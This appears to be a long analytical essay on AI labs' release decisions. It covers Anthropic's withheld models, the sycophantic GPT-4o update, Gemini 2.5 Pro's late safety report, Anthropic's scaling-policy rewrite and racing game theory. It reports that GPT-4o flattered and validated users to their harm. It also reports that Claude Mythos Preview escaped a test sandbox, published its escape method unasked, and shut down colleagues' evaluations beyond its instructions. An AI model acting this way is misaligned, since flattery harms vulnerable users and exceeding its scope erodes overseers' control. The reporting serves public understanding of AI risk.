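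Some supporters concluded from Anthropic's conduct and from private conversations with Amodei that the company would build models as good as any in the world for its safety research, but would not release one that was better than its rivals' public models. They thought this would let Anthropic keep up with the race without accelerating it. Moskovitz understood this to be an explicit policy, according to a forum commentator who had seen his post before it was taken down. The essayist Gwern reported the same impression from a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, while Claude was still private. The first two public versions of Claude were consistent with this, because both were weaker than GPT-4.

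Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 did not fit this policy, because by some measures the model was the most capable available to the public, ahead of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Critics accused the company of abandoning a commitment without admitting it. They pointed out that Moskovitz and Gwern had each reported much the same policy, and that in March 2023 Anthropic itself had publicly linked Claude's release to the narrowing gap with other public models. They said that if circumstances had changed, Anthropic should have announced that its policy had changed too.

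Several employees told one of these critics that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment. At most, they said, holding back might have been its general strategy a couple of years earlier. Another forum commentator knew of no public statement that Anthropic would stay behind, and found it hard to imagine the company asking investors for billions of dollars to build a deliberately inferior product. The March 2023 statement also warned that too much caution could leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the best. Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic's goal had been "to stay on the frontier", and that it tried "not to make too many promises" and to keep those it made.

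The employees are right about the public record. Anthropic explained why it had delayed one model, but didn't say it would always let another company release first. The release of Claude 3 is also consistent with the reasons Amodei has given for the delay. He called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that a few companies could see how powerful the models were but none had yet released one. That situation ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

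The private conversations are harder to dismiss, because an investor and an outside writer are unlikely to have invented the same detailed policy independently. They may have mistaken Amodei's description of his current plans for a promise, or he may have said something stronger. Outsiders cannot tell which without a record of the conversations. One critic argued that even an innocent misunderstanding was serious when it concerned a major investor and a technology that might be very dangerous.

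Anthropic therefore lost some people's trust by releasing its best model, although it had broken no published rule. It had held Claude back without saying what it would do with later models, and its admirers assumed it was following a general rule. In Quek's terms, they treated an instalment cost as if Anthropic had also tied its hands, and they reacted as if it had broken a promise, whether or not it had made one. The damage seems to have been limited. The evidence for it comes mostly from forum posts by people who follow AI safety closely, and Perrigo found in 2024 that Anthropic's reputation for caution had mostly endured.

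Anthropic could have prevented much of the confusion with a short statement after ChatGPT came out, explaining that it had waited only to avoid starting a race and that it might release the most capable model itself in future. It would have faced less criticism in 2024, though people would also have admired it less in 2023.

In a March 2023 statement, Anthropic promised rules that outsiders could check, and it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI and Google later adopted similar policies, so the written rules had a more visible influence on rivals than the delay did. Written commitments can also disappoint people, but when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, anyone could compare the old text with the new.

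## GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025: releases on a commercial timetable

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Google each made a release that a more cautious company might have held back. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model flatter people. A month earlier, Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had pledged to publish. If holding a model back earns trust, releasing one too early should lose some, so these cases are a useful comparison for GPT-2 and Claude.

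### How the flattering update passed OpenAI's checks

Researchers call the fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model pursuing human approval above all else. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, OpenAI admitted that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

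The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them in several ways, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

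OpenAI then checked the update in four ways. The update generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. It also did well on safety tests, but those that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users liked the new version. Finally, experienced staff talked with the model, and some thought it "felt" slightly off.

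Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to this version of the chatbot, and the return rate had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found this version too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

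OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. It launched because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and training had caused the problem by rewarding answers that people liked. A better test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

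The case also shows a gap in the strong reading of "safety first", since OpenAI could have followed it exactly and still launched. The company did not yet treat a model's personality as a safety matter. Less than two weeks earlier, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) noted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, it had removed persuasion from the dangers it assessed under its Preparedness Framework. That category covered models that manipulate people, so it might not have caught one that merely agreed with them.

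### A fast withdrawal to another flawed version

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

However, the earlier version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5.

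OpenAI also changed its rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a launch even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its reviews, planned an extra trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations. But it set no numerical limit for behaviour, so managers still have to decide how much weight to give a tester's unease.

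### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google had promised several times to report on its models' safety. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the best existing model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe Google's similar promises under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The White House pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

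| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google launched the model, labelled "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google published a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | 34 | Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations |
| 17 June | 84 | Google dated its full technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | British parliamentarians published a letter of complaint |

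On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, meaning limited and meant to gather feedback. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card with the production version. But TIME reported that a few days before she spoke, Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions. Google had said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

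Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) then set out a rule that Google would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. Since Google decides when a model leaves preview, it also decides when the report is due.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that Google had either launched before it finished testing or was now withholding results until full release. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In the pages it added on 28 April, Google reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, so there is no sign that the delay hid a serious danger. Still, users had to take Google's word for that for more than a month. If the results existed in March, Google could have published a summary without delaying the launch.

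Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the launch. Google named three companies among its other external testers.

TIME reported that 60 parliamentarians signed the August letter. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign, so the number partly reflects a well-organised campaign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

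Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and it published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. By late August, Elon Musk's company xAI had yet to publish one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Each lapse made the next less noticeable. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is now a public list with dates, but its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives only the latest update, 27 June 2025, and does not show that the first card was three weeks late.

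### Learning from wide use

Both companies defended early release by arguing that wide use finds problems that testing misses. OpenAI wrote that "real-world use helps us spot problems" with subtle matters such as tone, and Doshi made a similar case for experimental releases.

Arithmetic gives the argument some support. Suppose an update causes a serious crisis for one user in a million during its first week. A trial with 100,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such case. A release to 500 million people would almost certainly reveal the problem, but it would harm about 500 of them. Releasing to 3 million people first would give a 95% chance of at least one case and would harm about three people.

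The case is harder to notice than this suggests. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not the chatbot had contributed. At that rate, a group of 3 million users would include about 2,100 such people, and three extra cases would go unnoticed unless somebody investigated each one.

Early release worked reasonably well as a test of the April update to GPT-4o. Users complained at once, OpenAI could restore an earlier version, and many of the complaints were about absurd praise. One user had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and received an encouraging reply.

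It worked badly for the less obvious sycophancy that remained. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery keep using it, so the company's usage figures improve even when some users come to harm. In March Altman had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how much harm the chatbot caused, and they are not specific to the update that OpenAI withdrew, but restoring an older model cannot undo them.

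OpenAI could also learn how a model affected users without a mass release. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have caused the problems, or people who already had problems might have used ChatGPT more. Even so, a longer study of this kind could reveal dependence that would look like success in a brief preference trial. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

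The case for learning from users after release is even weaker for dangers such as hacking or biological weapons. An attacker who gets useful help has no reason to report it, so the developer may not learn of the problem until an attack happens. Google needed evidence on these risks before launch. The hope of learning from users could justify releasing Gemini's ordinary features early, but it didn't justify publishing the safety results late.

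### What the companies lost

ChatGPT kept growing. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put weekly users at 500 million, and by that autumn there were 800 million. Growth might have been faster without the episode, but any loss of trust was too small to show in the total, and no published figures link the update to a fall in revenue. OpenAI also recovered some goodwill by being candid. The programmer Simon Willison had criticised the first statement as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer account (Willison, 2025).

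GPT-5, OpenAI's more cautious model, seems to have caused it more immediate commercial trouble. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users thought it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. The company's goals included raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

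The legal consequences came later and could be much larger. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, blaming GPT-4o's sycophancy and humanlike manner (Fortune, 2025). His conversations with ChatGPT had begun in September 2024, long before the withdrawn update. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Another complaint, described by the Tech Justice Law Project, challenges the defence of early release, accusing OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products and "learning from what happens".

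By December 2026 California courts were coordinating 33 such lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida had sued in June, when its attorney general said that OpenAI had chosen "the AI race" over safety. Eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and also of testing too little between releases and using sycophancy to keep people engaged. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, but no judgment or fine had been reported by the start of December.

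These suits are the best evidence that haste can damage a company's standing with officials. They also cover children's data, bad medical advice and the conduct of AI agents, so nobody can say how much of the states' hostility comes from one update. States using a similar legal approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A penalty of that size would equal about 0.2% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in late 2025.

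Google appears to have faced no penalty beyond criticism. Its pledges were voluntary, Britain had put off its plans to regulate AI, and the Trump administration favoured light regulation. There is no reported fine, and no sign that customers left because of the missing report. Google also did not slow all its releases. Shao (2026) reported that the company released one Gemini Flash model only three weeks after the last, though it repeatedly delayed the larger Pro version.

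In the inequality used for Claude, B stood for the value of the trust that a company earns by waiting. That trust should be measured against the trust the company would have had if it had launched. If launching early loses a company almost no trust, B is small, so waiting gains it little unless people reward the wait. A costly delay then becomes better evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company has no reason to accept it. But fewer companies will wait, since only those that care enough about the harm will find it worthwhile.

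Large court awards would make rushed releases more expensive, and because the states are suing over claims of safety, they would also make it riskier for a company to overstate its caution. The penalty would still come long after the release. The first state sued OpenAI thirteen months after the April update, whereas the test results that favoured launching were available before the decision.

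## Anthropic's policy change in February 2026: the argument from competition

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly because of what rivals might do. Since 2023 the company had said it would stop developing or releasing models if its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy contains no such general promise.

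### From a promise to a plan

METR helped devise this kind of policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it called such policies a first step and said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Level 3, for example, mainly guards against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic meets it partly with programs that screen requests and answers. The company left the higher levels largely undefined, but it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the level a model required.

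The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened over time.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if safeguards were not ready | The exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | A rival passing the same capability threshold, or about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards |
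| 3.0, February 2026 | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | None needed, because Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |

Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards on the grounds that a rival had already created the danger and that Anthropic would add little to it. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up, but under version 3.0 it starts from more modest ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

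Anthropic kept its Level 3 protections. It moved its most demanding goals, such as stopping a foreign government from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added two kinds of public document: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers its public models and its riskiest internal ones.

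The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The extra approval requirement makes the argument from competition harder to use casually.

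### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor also reported.

Anthropic argues in the policy's introduction that the danger to society depends on every developer's models together, so if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It says the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence what happens next.

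This argument is strongest when careless rivals are close behind, because a company with a year's lead could pause for three months and still be ahead. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument also treats the rivals' speed as fixed. But a company that keeps releasing better models gives its competitors a reason to hurry, so it may help to create the race it describes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's wider strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are inadequate.

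Anthropic (2026) gave another reason besides competition when it announced the new version, saying that capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

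Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force a very costly pause.

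Even a company with no competitors would have ambiguous tests and staff who were tempted to read them favourably. If developers agreed to wait, they would no longer fear falling behind, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence was bad enough to stop.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates an obligation for Anthropic. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December.

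| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it can |
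| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard reduces an important risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it meets the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress is running at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Each promise to delay applies only to models at this level, so the promises might not cover a model that was dangerous for another reason, such as its skill at hacking. This became relevant in April, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it judged under the new policy.

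Companies hide their internal models and security arrangements from one another, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a situation applies. The promises also leave out the case that matters most for the argument from competition, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has promised only to use its judgement. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, which allows a pause but does not require one.

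The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead is still a real restriction, since that is when waiting has the smallest downside and does the most good. But a competitor can release Anthropic from it by catching up.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI already had a clause of this kind. If a rival releases a poorly protected model, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards as long as it stays more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still starts from the stronger safeguards and can weaken them only after a rival releases such a model.

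Even so, one careless launch could weaken safeguards at other companies. Suppose OpenAI would normally require safeguards of strength 8 on a ten-point scale, and a rival launches a model with safeguards of strength 2. OpenAI must stay above 2, but it could go well below 8 if it judged that a second dangerous model would add little harm. Each such model on the market makes that judgement easier to reach.

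Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that it might not adopt them itself unless other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's change attracted more attention than its rivals' clauses largely because people had believed that Anthropic would stop even if others did not.

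### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when the argument from competition works. Two companies have each finished a model and must decide whether to release it now or wait for better safeguards, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one company, and the other faces the same ones.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 5 | 1 |
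| Company releases | 6 | 3 |

If its rival waits, a company gets 6 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If its rival releases, it gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, so both companies release and get 3 each, although each would have gotten 5 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied the name to the leading AI companies.

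Now suppose that regulators, customers and others give a company a reward worth t for waiting. Waiting is then worth 5 + t if the rival also waits and 1 + t if the rival releases.

- If t is below 1, releasing is still better whatever the rival does.
- If t is between 1 and 2, each company does better to wait if the other waits and to release if the other releases.
- If t is above 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

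If each point is worth $500 million, a trust reward of $400 million does not make waiting worthwhile. A reward of $750 million does so only if the rival also waits, and a reward of more than $1 billion does so even if the rival releases. Even if restraint builds trust, therefore, that does not defeat the argument from competition unless the trust reward, t, is large.

In the middle range, a company's decision depends on what it expects of its rival. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting is better when

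5p + 1(1 − p) + t > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2 − t. With t at 1.5, a company should wait if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. With t at 1.2, it needs to be more than 80% confident. Public promises and inspections can help here by raising p, but they achieve nothing by this route when t is below 1, because a company would then release even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

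Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits the middle range. Anthropic could keep it without losing money if it could verify what the others were doing, but that is difficult. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). A release is much easier to observe than a training run, so companies could more easily verify an agreement to delay launches than one to halt development.

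The value of t may also depend on what the rival does. If people reward a company mainly for looking safer than its competitors, t will be smaller when both companies wait than when one waits alone. Suppose t is 2.5 for a company that waits alone and 0.5 for each when both wait. If the rival releases, waiting is worth 3.5 and releasing is worth 3. If the rival waits, waiting is worth 5.5 and releasing is worth 6. One company will therefore tend to wait and the other to release, so a reputation for caution could support one careful company without making the industry careful.

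Companies also face this choice more than once. Suppose each agrees to wait if the other has always waited, and to release in every round after a breach. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Even with t at zero, a company should keep the agreement if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This arrangement fails if companies cannot see breaches, or if one of them expects the current race to decide the outcome permanently.

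There is little evidence on the size of t. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way a company might earn it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, restraint can help a company recruit scarce staff as well as earn goodwill. But as Mowshowitz points out, recruits have an obvious reason to give Anthropic flattering explanations for their choice. Copying an inexpensive practice is also much easier than delaying a valuable product.

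Concern about the harm a release could cause has the same effect on a company's choice as a larger t, and so does the prospect of fines and lawsuits. Trust is therefore only one of several things that can change the outcome.

### What researchers have found about races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of the problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

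The outcome also depends on enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing to another. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can afford precautions of

s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. Any more, and the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can double its precautions and the chance falls to 40%. The model supports Anthropic's decision to promise most when it has a clear lead, but it also shows how little safety a narrow lead can buy.

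Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can telling them more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. This is awkward for Anthropic, which has to monitor competitors' progress to know when its promises apply. But in the model, one winner takes everything, whereas companies that sell chatbots can share a market for years.

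Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate, and each factor corresponds to a number in the game above.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the others to cooperate | Raise p |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | Raise the 5 |
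| Low exposure | A developer loses little by cooperating alone | Raise the 1 |
| Low advantage | A developer gains little by defecting alone | Lower the 6 |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates | Lower the 3 |

"Trust" here means one developer's confidence in another, not the public's confidence in a careful company. The three researchers suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on safety research, being more open where appropriate, and rewarding developers that meet common standards. They treat the payoffs as something companies and governments can change. If a company cites competition as a reason for releasing a model, it is therefore fair to ask what the company has done to change those payoffs.

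Economic research suggests that the pressure to rush is greatest where the prize is largest. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists racing to publish protein structures. They found that the most promising structures attracted the most competition, and that scientists finished them faster and less well. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The study is about biology rather than AI, but it draws on real decisions and suggests that reducing the reward for coming first can improve quality.

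In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman examine how quickly an economy should adopt a risky new technology. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, so gradual adoption is best. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can justify slower adoption. Companies that do not bear the full cost of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. An agreement among rivals would not necessarily solve this problem, since the companies could all agree on a date that was too early for everyone else.

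### Was the promise worthless?

Many of Anthropic's critics cared less about the argument from competition than about having been misled. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the policy's conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the sceptic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

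Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that Anthropic had benefited from this impression. He said the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the early policy and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism. He rejected the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Thomas also said staff had access to early discussion of a similar change in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

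Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said AI companies abandon expensive safety promises when the time comes to keep them, and he could recall only one exception. The physicist Max Tegmark blamed AI companies for the race. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that he told Axios the companies had held up regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law.

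Defenders reply that Anthropic's realistic alternatives were worse. GovAI lists three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which the company thought would cost it the ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative about the change but came to prefer this last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

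Being honest about breaking a promise does not achieve what the promise was for. In the game, a promise to wait works by adding a penalty, k, for releasing. A company then waits alone if t + k is above 2. But if it can rewrite the promise first, the penalty is only as large as the loss it suffers from rewriting. Anthropic received hostile headlines and lost the confidence of some close observers, evidently a smaller loss than it expected from a long pause. Other companies' promises to halt deserve similar doubt unless a law, a contract or an outside body imposes a large penalty for revising them.

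The old policy still had some value. By Anthropic's account, it pushed the company to build the Level 3 safeguards that it activated in May 2025. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. The penalty was large enough to make a company do costly but manageable work. Nobody knows whether the penalty would have stopped a launch, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected to struggle.

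The new goals may work in the same modest way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them in October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, and compared the results with those of outside testers competing for rewards. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to give up revenue.

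A pause would have raised the alarm more effectively. GovAI notes that a company that stopped its own work would attract far more attention than one that admitted to unacceptable risk in a report and then justified going ahead. Chris Painter of METR feared that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that alarmed anyone.

If Anthropic believes that competition prevents it from waiting, it has a strong reason to seek rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, GovAI thought that Anthropic was doing less to seek such rules than this reasoning called for. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic's leaders joined a call for government help in slowing AI development. But in October, safety advocates said that a bill Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked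 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and limit the speed of development. OpenAI had also argued for public rules. In a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a short delay, and its cost is uncertain. *Anthropic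 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have valued the company's caution, or they may have expected the delay to cost it very little.

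## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: a finished model kept from the public

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not sell it to the general public. About 50 organisations received the model, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic had withheld the first Claude in 2022 without announcing it, but this time it explained the decision in its *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks in more than 200 pages.

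### From training to the announcement

Early results during training suggested the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic normally let its staff use a new version as soon as its tests during training looked good. But for the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

During that day only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the internal tools that let a model act on its own. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they gave the model a week's worth of real requests from the company's programmers, and security specialists tried to persuade it to steal its own weights. Staff found no sign that it was pursuing hidden aims, and research leaders approved wider use. Internal deployment began on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy.

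The review missed the worst behaviour, and Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to a researcher. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all the similar ones that other staff were running.

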